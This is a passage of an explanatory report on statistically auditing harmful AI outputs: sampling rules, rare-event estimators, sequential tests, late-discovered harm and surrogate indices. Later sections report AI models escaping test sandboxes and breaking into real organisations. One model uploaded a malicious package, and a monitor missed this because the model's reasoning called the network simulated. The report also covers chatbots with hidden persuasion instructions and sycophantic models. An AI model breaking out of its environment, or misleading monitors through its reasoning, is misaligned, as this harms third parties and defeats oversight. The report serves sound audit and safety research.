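The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Its estimates also depended heavily on wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, but the most harmful of 25 rewordings had an estimate of 0.0015. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary answers, which is too few to check the first figure. The finding about wording is still credible, because under ordinary sampling the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer tries.

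To build the unsafe version, the auditor needs the model's weights, which an outside body may not have. A method from October 2026 also needs access to the model's internals but samples only from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes pausing a batch of partly written answers, sorting them into groups, and giving each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with weight 0.01, and two look likely to turn harmful. The method continues those two as 50 copies with weight 0.0004 each, and draws 50 continuations from the other 98 with weight 0.0196 each. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor. The samples also stay usable if the definition of harm later widens.

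On three categories of harmful request, its average estimates differed from a large reference sample by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method, though each method was run only five times. In a test on an event with probability 0.0000124, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but its estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability itself.

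*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random inputs would make a model produce one particular word or word fragment, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method searches the model's internal states instead of texts. It splits the rare event into steps, so that a probability of one in a hundred million might become eight successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it keeps the states closest to producing the target and varies them slightly.

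A sample of logs could not measure such small probabilities, but the tests covered only models with one, two or four layers, and some of the internal states may not correspond to any real text. The new method had less bias than an older one that tends to overestimate, but the older one did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A regulator worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the older method.

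Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a question about scale: if no test question has produced a harmful answer so far, how bad will the worst of many more questions be? They estimate $Q(c)$ for each test question and fit a curve to the ten largest values. If $Q_n$ is the level that one question in $n$ exceeds, the curve is

$$-\log Q_n = k\,n^{-\beta}$$

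so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q_n$ by the same factor. Suppose one question in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. On a base-10 scale, $-\log Q_n$ has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more steps bring it to 1.69, so among 100,000 questions the worst should have about a 2% chance.

Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast misuse across 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether to worry, but too coarse for publishing a rate. The forecasts also depend on future questions resembling the test questions, but people trying to misuse a model will adapt.

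None of these methods alone gives the share of harmful answers that users received. That share depends on which questions people asked and how often, and the log records both. It also reflects the filters, stored answers and earlier conversation that were in place at the time. If the auditor draws questions from the log, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q(c_i)$$

and the methods for single questions can help to estimate it. The gain may be modest. In the three-stratum example, suppose each question's $Q(c)$ equals the harm rate in its stratum. Knowing $Q(c)$ exactly for a thousand randomly drawn questions would reduce the standard error only from 0.253 to 0.176 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about which questions enter the sample. Errors in judging also return. The methods measure how often an AI judge would call an answer harmful, so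 a false-positive rate of 0.1% can swamp a true probability of one in a million.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response, and has the new model write a replacement. It uses the results to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested these forecasts on kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of more than 1.5. In 8 of 11 cases, the forecast was closer to the rate after release than the previous model's rate was. OpenAI can check the forecasts this way only by taking the same measurement on real traffic once the new model is in use.

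## Does the best rule change if the aim is to catch harmful outputs or test a limit?

In the three-stratum example, an operator who wants to find and correct as many harmful answers as possible should use all 1,000 reviews on the high stratum, where about 950 answers are harmful. With the same number of reviews, uncertainty sampling would find about 500 harmful answers, Neyman allocation 69 and random sampling 6. But the operator would learn almost nothing about $R$ from reviewing only the high stratum, because the other 5,490 harmful answers are in strata that nobody reviewed.

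### Finding harm and measuring it

Garnett and colleagues derived the best choice for each aim when one review remains. For finding members of a class, it is the output most likely to belong to the class. For estimating the class's share of the pool, it is the output whose label is expected to reduce the variance of the estimate most. An operator trying to catch harmful outputs would therefore first review an answer that is certain to be harmful, but that review would not help someone estimating $R$, who can count the answer as harmful without it.

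They tried both rules on a citation network of 38,079 papers, 2,198 of them from one conference. With 500 labels, the search rule found an average of 167 papers from the conference, while random choice would be expected to find 29. In a separate test with 75 labels, the rule that targeted the proportion eventually estimated it much better than uncertainty sampling, which did about as well as random choice.

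The output most likely to be harmful is not always the best one to review next when several reviews remain. Suppose two answers about the same drug are either both harmful, with probability 30%, or both harmless, and an unrelated answer has a 35% chance of being harmful. An operator with two reviews who starts with the unrelated answer will find 0.65 harmful answers on average. Starting with one of the pair raises this to 0.845, because the operator can then review the other one if the first is harmful, or the unrelated answer if it is harmless. In a search for conference papers, planning three reviews ahead raised the number found from 167 to 187.

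Reviews also differ in cost. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study which AI responses to send to an editor who may correct them. They prove that the best policy sends response $z$ when

$$\eta(z) > \alpha + \beta\,c(z)$$

where $\eta(z)$ is the probability that the editor would change the response and $c(z)$ is the cost of checking it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the budget and on how many unnecessary checks the operator will accept. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.02$ per minute, a two-minute check needs a 14% chance of a correction and a ten-minute check needs 30%. A response with a 95% chance of needing correction always ranks above an equally costly one with a 50% chance, so uncertainty has no special value here.

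The operator never sees labels for the responses that the policy skips. Mirrokni and colleagues could count missed errors in their experiments only because they had labels for every response. In a live system, the operator would need to send some randomly chosen responses for review to estimate how many harmful ones get through.

### Wrong answers given with confidence

A policy that ranks answers by risk will miss errors that show no sign of doubt. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how often language models make such errors when answering numerical questions about company filings. Three models, with eight or nine billion parameters, each answered about 6,100 questions. Wang called an answer confident if the model gave the same answer in eight further attempts. Depending on the model, 5% to 19% of all answers were confident and wrong.

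Wang then compared policies for choosing 20% of the answers for review. Two used output-level signals. The first signal was the model's reply when asked whether its answer was correct, and the second combined that reply with the probabilities of the words in the answer. Two more policies used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity either just before or while it answered. The table gives the share of confidently wrong answers that each kind of policy caught.

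| Model | Output-level signals | Internal-state probes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 23–25% | 38–40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7–11% | 26–30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 33–34% |

Random review would catch 20%. For Llama, the output-level policies did worse than random review because they used the budget on answers that showed clear signs of uncertainty. They were much better at finding errors in general. The combined output signals caught 38% of all wrong answers for each model, while the probe of the model's activity during the answer caught 38% to 45%.

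These signals measure the answering model's uncertainty, whereas uncertainty sampling uses a harm classifier's uncertainty about the label. Neither would flag a harmful answer in the low stratum. An outside auditor may be unable to use probes, which require access to the model's internal activity. A probe trained on one of Wang's two sets of financial questions also usually did worse on the other set than output-level signals did.

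Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found much the same on mathematics problems. With a review budget of 5%, probes caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more errors than the model's own assessment in all six combinations of model and dataset. When they trained a probe on one dataset and used it on the other, the model's own assessment ranked errors better than the probe did in five of six cases. The datasets also differed in numerical precision and length limit, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.

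They also show why AUROC, a common measure of detectors, can mislead an operator. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. At a given error rate, it depends only on the average share of errors caught across all possible budgets, so performance at an 80% budget counts as much as at 5%. For one model, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the model's own assessment (0.858 against 0.873), but with a 5% budget the probe caught 40% of the errors and the assessment caught 31%. An operator should therefore compare detectors at the budget available for review.

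Even very good detection may leave most of the harm in place when the budget is small. If reviewers read a share $b$ of the pool and find a share $c$ of the harmful outputs, the harm rate among the unread outputs is

$$R\,\frac{1-c}{1-b}$$

For the operator who finds 950 of the 6,440 harmful answers, this is 0.55%, compared with 0.64% before.

### What a review can change

Finding an error helps only if someone can do something about it. A company can withdraw a stored answer before more people see it, but may have no way to reach the person who read a harmful answer last month. *Risk Is Not Review Value* ranks answers by

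$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{risk} \times \text{scope for correction} \times \text{severity}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. With a budget of 144 reviews, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%. The results were this close because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers, and both rankings were at or near that limit. The rankings differed more in how many errors reviewers could fix. After repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers were still wrong under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking.

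That gain rests on strong assumptions. The researchers chose the scope for correction by hand, giving a wrong number 1.0 and an overstated claim 0.09. They set every review's cost to 1 and used fixed rules to decide which errors counted as repaired. Both the ranking and the repair rules depended on the type of error, so some advantage was built in. Raising the two hand-set components of the scope for correction by 0.2 removed the advantage. The review-value ranking also raised the severity-weighted share of errors left unreviewed from 55% to 67%, and no overstated claim received a review. This could make it a poor choice for a medicines chatbot, whose most dangerous answer may take a pharmacist an hour to correct.

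Gulati and Wunder studied real errors, but instead of sending answers to people, they had the model solve a problem five more times and took the majority answer. For Llama 3.1, this corrected 120 of 1,308 answers, but many wrong answers stayed wrong and 28 right answers became wrong. When they reran only a tenth of the problems, choosing them by the probe's estimate of error improved on random choice by 26% as much as perfect foresight would have.

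### Testing the overall rate against a limit

A regulator may only want to know whether $R$ is below a limit. In the three-stratum example, $R$ is 0.644%, and a thousand reviews under Neyman allocation give a standard error of 0.114 percentage points. That puts the estimate about three standard errors below a limit of 1%. If the limit is 0.7%, an equally clear answer would take about 40,000 reviews, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between $R$ and the limit.

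The regulator doesn't know that distance in advance, so it makes sense to check the evidence as labels arrive and stop when it is clear. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because someone who repeats such a test after every label will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

*Testing by betting* solves the problem. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets against the hypothesis before each review, and rejects the hypothesis as soon as the money reaches 20 units. If the hypothesis is true, no bet makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units, and so of a false rejection, is at most 5%. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

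Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use this method to test whether an update has changed a model's average accuracy by more than some tolerance. They draw outputs with known probabilities and use human labels to correct an AI judge's predictions, as in the corrected estimates described earlier. But the best sampling probabilities for this test differ from those given by Neyman allocation.

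Neyman allocation rarely samples outputs the judge is confident about, so a human label that contradicts the judge on one of them gets a very large weight. The test forbids any bet that could lose more than the auditor has, so the possibility of such a label keeps every bet small and evidence accumulates slowly. The best design therefore samples each output at least in proportion to how far its label could fall on the unfavourable side of the prediction. In the experiments, Neyman allocation used more labels when the judge was right 99.9% of the time than when it was right 93.3% of the time.

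In a harm audit, an answer's minimum sampling probability depends on what the auditor is trying to show. If the aim is to show that $R$ is below a limit, the unfavourable label is "harmful". That label would exceed the prediction by 0.999 for an answer with a score of 0.001 and by 0.5 for one with a score of 0.5, so the low-score answer's minimum is about twice the other's. If the aim is to show that $R$ is above the limit, the unfavourable label is "harmless". That label would be below the prediction by 0.001 for the low-score answer and by 0.5 for the other, so the low-score answer's minimum is 1/500 of the other's.

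### Searching for a group that fails

A system can meet a limit on average while failing badly for some group of users or questions. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test for this with two opposing hypotheses:

$$\begin{aligned}
H_{\text{model}}&:\quad V(S) \ge q \ \text{ for every group } S \text{ of at least a given size} \\
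H_{\text{auditor}}&:\quad V(S_t) < q \ \text{ for every review } t \ge m
\end{aligned}$$

$V(S)$ is the system's average score in group $S$, $q$ is the limit (not a sampling probability here), and $S_t$ is the group from which the auditor draws review $t$. The first hypothesis is that no sufficiently large group falls below the limit, so rejecting it shows that a failing group exists. The second is that the auditor's search will have found a failing group by review $m$, so rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

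To test the first hypothesis, the auditor multiplies the money after each label by the ratio of its probability under a lower score to its probability at the limit:

$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p(Y_k;\, q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\, q)}$$

Suppose the limit is 83% correct and the auditor bets on 63%. Each wrong output multiplies the money by $0.37/0.17 = 2.18$, and each correct one by $0.63/0.83 = 0.76$. If the group is exactly 83% correct, the average multiplier is 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. If the group is only 58% correct, the money should reach 20 units after about 18 reviews.

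The auditor can change groups at any time because, under the hypothesis, each bet must be fair or unfavourable whichever group it is on. In the experiments, small neural networks trained on the labels so far predicted which outputs would score badly. The automated auditor sampled from the 5% of outputs with the lowest predicted scores if those scores were below the limit. Otherwise, it explored outputs whose scores could plausibly be low.

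The second hypothesis needs the budget $m$ because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find a failing group later. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that before review $m$, a valid test's chance of correctly rejecting this hypothesis can't exceed the false-rejection rate the test allows.

The method was tried on a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. People had annotated all 2,268 combinations of 81 notes and 28 categories. The system agreed with the human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category and was below the 83% limit in 11 categories. The automated auditor sampled the weak categories most, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it. The best version of the test usually rejected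 the claim that the system was robust with fewer labels than the alternatives, except for an auditor who already knew some weak categories.

Even with this result, the overall rate could be well within the limit. The method cannot estimate $R$ because the auditor seeks out failures. Passing the audit can also be weak evidence that a system has no failures, since systems with known failures often passed when the researchers used weaker search strategies.

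An auditor should probably also limit the search to groups that someone could describe without knowing the labels, such as questions about one drug. Otherwise, if the system always gets the same inputs wrong, those inputs form a group with a score of zero. The first hypothesis is then false for any such system with an error rate of at least 5%, the minimum group size in the experiments.

The search takes longer when harm is rare. If the limit is 0.1% and harm in some group is 1%, even an auditor who knows the group and makes the best bet would need about 200 reviews.

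### Dividing one budget

Many auditors will want both to catch harm and to estimate its rate. Suppose the auditor of the medicines chatbot uses part of the budget to review random answers from the high stratum, and divides the rest between the other two strata by Neyman allocation. The first row of the table shows ordinary Neyman allocation over all three strata.

| Reviews for catching | Reviews for estimating | Harmful answers found | Standard error of $R$ (points) |
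|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 69 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 900 | 152 | 0.119 |
| 500 | 500 | 507 | 0.160 |
| 900 | 100 | 861 | 0.358 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 950 | no estimate |

Moving the first hundred reviews from estimating to catching harmful answers more than doubles the number found and hardly affects the estimate's precision. An equal split finds seven times as many as Neyman allocation, but the standard error is 40% larger. With only 100 reviews for estimating, the low stratum gets 87, and there is more than a 90% chance that the pharmacists will find nothing harmful there. The auditor still has to weight the results by stratum in every split.

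Tax authorities have the same problem. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate unpaid tax, and selects others by risk to collect it. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. They used records of random audits from 2006 to 2014 and allowed each selection rule 600 audits a year. Their method groups returns by predicted underpayment, draws more often from the groups with high predictions, and uses the known selection probabilities to weight the results.

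| Rule | Unpaid tax found | Average error of estimate | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | \$12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | \$43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted, with a small random sample for the estimate | \$41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Combined method, set for revenue | \$41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Combined method, set for a steadier estimate | \$40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

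Choosing the cases with the highest predictions found the most money, but the model's estimate of the total was badly biased. The combined method removed nearly all of that bias but found about 5% to 7% less revenue. Its estimates varied less than those from a small separate random sample but were much less precise than those from a fully random sample. *Reconciling Risk Allocation and Prevalence Estimation in Public Health Using Batched Bandits* (2021) applies a similar approach to door-to-door Covid-19 testing, where officials want both to find infected people and to know how common infection is. It shows that officials who allocate tests in batches can send more of them to the areas with the most infections and still get unbiased estimates of prevalence.

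## What if the outcome or the evidence of harm arrives after the review?

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as harm, a reviewer may have no way to record it yet. A *late-identified harm* is one that a review at the time could not have recorded, because the outcome, the evidence or the definition came later. When the definition is already settled, a reviewer can miss a harm for one of three reasons:

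- The outcome lies in the future, as when someone acts on bad advice a month after reading it.
- A fact is missing, as when an AI agent seems to attack a practice target that turns out to be a real company's server.
- The harm builds up over many conversations, each of which looks harmless.

Advice often takes effect after the conversation ends. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI model for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

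*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports both expert ratings and patient outcomes from a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who rated the visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two results are compatible because many patients recover despite a mistaken prescription and others stay ill after a correct one, so an auditor could not have learned from the physicians' ratings how the patients fared.

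### What today's label can tell

Let $y_i$ be today's review label for output $i$, and let $z_i$ be the later truth, which is 1 if the output turns out to have caused harm. The auditor wants the true rate

$$R_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

but has only the labels. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, limits what they can teach. Write $y$ and $z$ for the labels and later truths of the reviewed outputs. We can split the information that both together give about $R_z$ in two ways:

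$$I(R_z; z) + I(R_z; y \mid z) = I(R_z; y) + I(R_z; z \mid y)$$

Suppose that someone who knew $z$ would learn nothing more about $R_z$ from $y$. The second term on the left is then zero, and since mutual information is never negative,

$$I(R_z; y) = I(R_z; z) - I(R_z; z \mid y) \le I(R_z; z)$$

This holds however the auditor chose the outputs. A better selection rule can find more informative outputs, but today's labels on them cannot provide more information about the true rate than learning their true outcomes later would. The assumption could fail if, for example, reviewers missed a larger share of harms when harm was more common.

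Suppose the true rate of harm is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1%. Learning later whether one random answer was harmful gives 0.0021 bits of information about which rate is correct. If reviewers catch a known 20% of harms and raise no false alarms, a label from today's review gives 0.0004 bits, about a fifth as much. The auditor could compensate by doing five times as many reviews, then correct the recorded rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but the correction requires knowing the share of harms that reviewers catch.

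### A range that more reviews cannot narrow

Suppose reviewers flag 0.2% of the answers, never wrongly, and catch an unknown share $c$ of the true harms, somewhere between 20% and 100%. The flagged rate is $R_y = c\,R_z$, so

$$R_z = \frac{0.2\%}{c}$$

and the true rate lies between 0.2% and 1%. With 1,000 random reviews, the standard error of the flagged rate is 0.14 percentage points. With 100,000 it is about 0.013 points, and if pharmacists read all million answers it is zero. The true rate could still be anywhere between 0.2% and 1%. Second opinions would not help, because two pharmacists who read the same text lack the same facts. They may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

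Estimand-targeted sampling does not solve this problem if the auditor treats $y$ as the truth. The calculated uncertainty will keep shrinking, because it is uncertainty about $R_y$. Uncertainty sampling has a related weakness, because a classifier trained on review labels learns to predict what reviewers will say and may confidently give low scores to harms they cannot see.

The auditor can instead make $R_z$ the target and include the unknown catch rate in the model. If all true rates, and all catch rates between 20% and 100%, seem equally plausible at the start, the auditor's standard deviation for $R_z$ levels off at about 0.23 points as reviews accumulate. After that, another review is worth almost nothing, and the auditor should spend the money on finding out $z$ for some of the outputs.

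### Break-ins that looked like exercises

Companies test an AI model's hacking skills with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records for runs in which its Claude models had unexpectedly reached the internet.

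Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access involved break-ins at three real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the test environment had left the connection open without either company knowing.

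A reviewer reading one of these runs before July would have seen a model attacking a computer, as instructed, in what both companies believed was a closed exercise, and could reasonably have labelled the run harmless. The victims were unlikely to correct that label, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the activity.

The chance that 1,000 runs drawn at random would have included at least one of the six is

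$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{141{,}006}\right)^6 \approx 4.2\%$$

To have an even chance of finding a break-in, reviewers would have needed to read about 15,400 runs. The runs with break-ins each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If reviewers recognised only one break-in in five, the chance of finding any in a sample of 1,000 would drop below 1%. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

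These were test runs, not outputs given to users. The models' task was to attack something, and they ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, so six in 141,006 is not an estimate of how often Claude does this in ordinary use.

Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting the search because it looked for signs of internet access rather than judging whether each run seemed harmful. But it searched only the runs it thought could have had access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They had no chance of being selected in the first search, so reading more of the other transcripts would not have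 revealed the incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further cases as severe.

Some of the evidence was already in the records. In one run, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. When Anthropic later tested one of its automated monitors on this run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is only one run, but it suggests that reviewers should look at what a model did before reading its explanation.

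In another of the incidents, Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model had not remarked on the harm. This suggests that without that remark, the transcript may not have made clear that any harm had occurred.

Anthropic changed its interpretation of the runs after finding them. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. An auditor who recorded the cause of each incident in July would have had to revise those labels six weeks later.

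### Harm spread over many conversations

When harm builds up gradually, the right unit is a person rather than an output. Suppose a company secretly instructs a chatbot to change its users' political views. The quantity of interest is the average effect

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[A(1) - A(0)\big]$$

where $A(1)$ is a user's attitude after some weeks with the altered chatbot and $A(0)$ is what it would have been with the ordinary one. Each user has only one of these attitudes, so researchers have to compare randomly assigned groups.

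Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did this with 3,160 people. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an unaltered chatbot, and at the end some of their members also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

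The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the topic. A random sample of 1,000 of the group's 92,308 sessions would include about 34 where it came up. The sentences about it in a typical one totalled 54 words. A reviewer would see a passing remark about economic policy, which most rubrics would count as harmless. The pattern appears only when someone compares many replies with what each user thought beforehand.

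After eight weeks, the hidden instructions had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no clear sign of growth. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the topic received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but showed no sign of being more persuaded.

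So this study is better evidence against a large cumulative effect than for one. A determined company might shift opinions more, since the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade. But they also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, which would make the effect larger than on most political questions.

Small effects like this are expensive to measure because they require large samples. With 2,566 people in the main comparison, the standard error was 0.018 standard deviations. With 1,000 people it would have been about 0.029, almost as large as the effect. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could instead check whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions have become more politicised. This is cheaper and could expose hidden instructions, but it would not measure how much those instructions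 changed people's minds.

Slow effects can also include changes in people's habits that no single reply would show. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI model for three weeks or had no AI conversations. Compared with users of a neutral model, users of a sycophantic one (which tends to flatter and agree) had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

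### Following up a random subsample

The most direct remedy is to find out $z$ for a random subset of the outputs. For bad advice, someone could contact consenting users a month later. For an agent's actions, an engineer could check network records and ask who owns the machines it reached. For gradual harm, researchers would follow users over time and compare them with a control group.

Suppose pharmacists have read a random sample of $n$ answers, and the auditor follows up $m$ of these at random. The estimate is

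$$\hat{R}_z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{reviewed}} y_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{followed up}} (z_i - y_i)$$

This is the corrected estimate used earlier, with the pharmacist's label in place of the classifier's prediction, so it is unbiased even if the labels are poor.

The follow-ups have to include answers that the pharmacists cleared, because contacting only the people who received flagged answers can reveal false alarms but not missed harms. In the example with a flagged rate of 0.2%, following up 1,000 random cleared answers can narrow the range of possible true rates, which even a million reviews would leave unchanged. If the true rate is 1%, about eight of the 1,000 will turn out to be harmful, and the auditor can estimate the true rate with a standard error of about 0.28 percentage points. If none is harmful, the true rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence.

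But missing replies can undo much of this. If the auditor cannot learn what happened after 50 of the 1,000 answers, those cases could add up to 5 percentage points to the rate among cleared answers, far more than the rate the auditor is trying to measure. People who became seriously ill may also be less likely to reply. In the persuasion study, 81% of participants completed the final survey. That is good for a study of average attitudes, but it would leave a very wide range of possible rates for a rare harm unless the auditor assumed that the missing people were like the others.

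### Modelling the delay

If harms surface gradually, the auditor can model how long they take. Let $F(t)$ be the share of eventual harms that surface within $t$ days. If answer $i$ is $t_i$ days old, an estimate of the true rate is

$$\hat{R}_z = \frac{\text{harms that have surfaced}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(t_i)}$$

Suppose all million answers are 30 days old, 2,000 harms have surfaced, and a fifth of harms surface within 30 days. Counting every other answer as harmless would give a rate of 0.2%, but the model gives $2{,}000/200{,}000 = 1\%$. The fraction that surfaces within 30 days, $F(30)$, is the unknown catch rate from the earlier example, and older answers can help to estimate it.

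The method assumes that harms surface at the same pace as before and that all of them surface eventually. The second assumption is often wrong. An answer that caused unnoticed harm looks the same as a harmless one, however long the auditor waits. The break-ins show that even organisations with computer systems to protect may not notice harm.

Online companies face a similar problem when they test a change to a product. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives the example of a shop that enrols customers evenly over four weeks and gives each one two weeks to buy something. During enrolment, the share of enrolled customers whose two weeks are over at week $t$ is $(t-2)/t$, which is only one fifth at week 2.5. These customers enrolled first, so they can stand in for the rest only if customers and their behaviour stay much the same. In Chen's simulations, estimates based on early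 customers failed when the effect changed during enrolment. An auditor would have the same difficulty if the company updated the chatbot halfway through the month.

### Early signs as stand-ins

An auditor who cannot wait at all may have to predict later harm from early signs, such as a confused follow-up question or a complaint. *Surrogate index* is the name for a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-term measurements, as *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines it. (It is different from the surrogate model described earlier, which predicts an expert's verdict.) With early signs $S$ and other known features $X$, the auditor learns from old cases

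$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid S = s, X = x]$$

and averages this prediction over the new ones. Researchers mostly use the index to compare two versions of something in a randomised experiment.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two assumptions besides a fair comparison between the versions. *Surrogacy* means that once we know the early signs and other features, the version a person used gives no further information about the outcome. *Comparability* means that the early signs predict the outcome in the new data as they did in the old. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that both assumptions require a stable relationship between early signs and later outcomes, and that the estimate can be biased if surrogacy fails.

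Suppose that in the past, 20% of answers that drew a complaint led to harm, compared with 0.1% of the others. Complaints followed 1% of answers, so the overall harm rate was 0.30%. A new version of the medicines chatbot draws complaints on only 0.5% of answers, so the index predicts that harm has fallen to 0.20%. But perhaps the new version sounds more convincing, and fewer of the people who receive wrong answers complain. If the harm rate among answers without complaints has risen to 0.3%, the overall rate is now 0.40%. The index misses this increase because the additional harm comes from answers that drew no complaint.

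Early reactions to AI models can also change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 people talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. People rated models that behaved like a friend 11 percentage points more engaging than models that kept their distance in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users of the friendlier models still reported more sadness when conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Someone who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the friendlier models' lasting appeal and missed users' attachment to them. An index trained on earlier four-week studies might do better if people reacted to the new model in the same way.

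In one of Chen's tests, the index used early signs to predict purchases in data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. Its estimate of the campaign's effect was off by 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. A statistical check detected this kind of failure in just 11% of trials. The same check detected the failure in data on 14 million users, but few audits will have that many outcomes.

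In Chen's comparisons, a correction based on a random subsample with known outcomes, like the follow-up estimate above, was much more reliable than the index, although it improved precision less when the index's assumptions held. It also had trouble with rare outcomes. In a sample of 30,000 users who seldom bought anything, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. Chen recommends using the corrected estimate as the main result when there are enough observed outcomes, and the index only to check how much the conclusion depends on the method.

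Following up old cases can only partly check an index. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that an accurate prediction in one study does not guarantee similar accuracy in another. An auditor who uses early signs should therefore follow up a random sample of people each time the chatbot changes, including those who showed no early sign of harm.

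## What if the kind of harm had not been defined when the outputs were sampled?

Suppose a user tells the medicines chatbot that they feel fine and want to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot praises them for listening to their body. Every fact in the answer is correct. The pharmacists' rubric covers wrong doses, missed interactions and false claims, so they mark the answer harmless. The classifier was trained on labels like theirs, so it gives the answer a score near zero.

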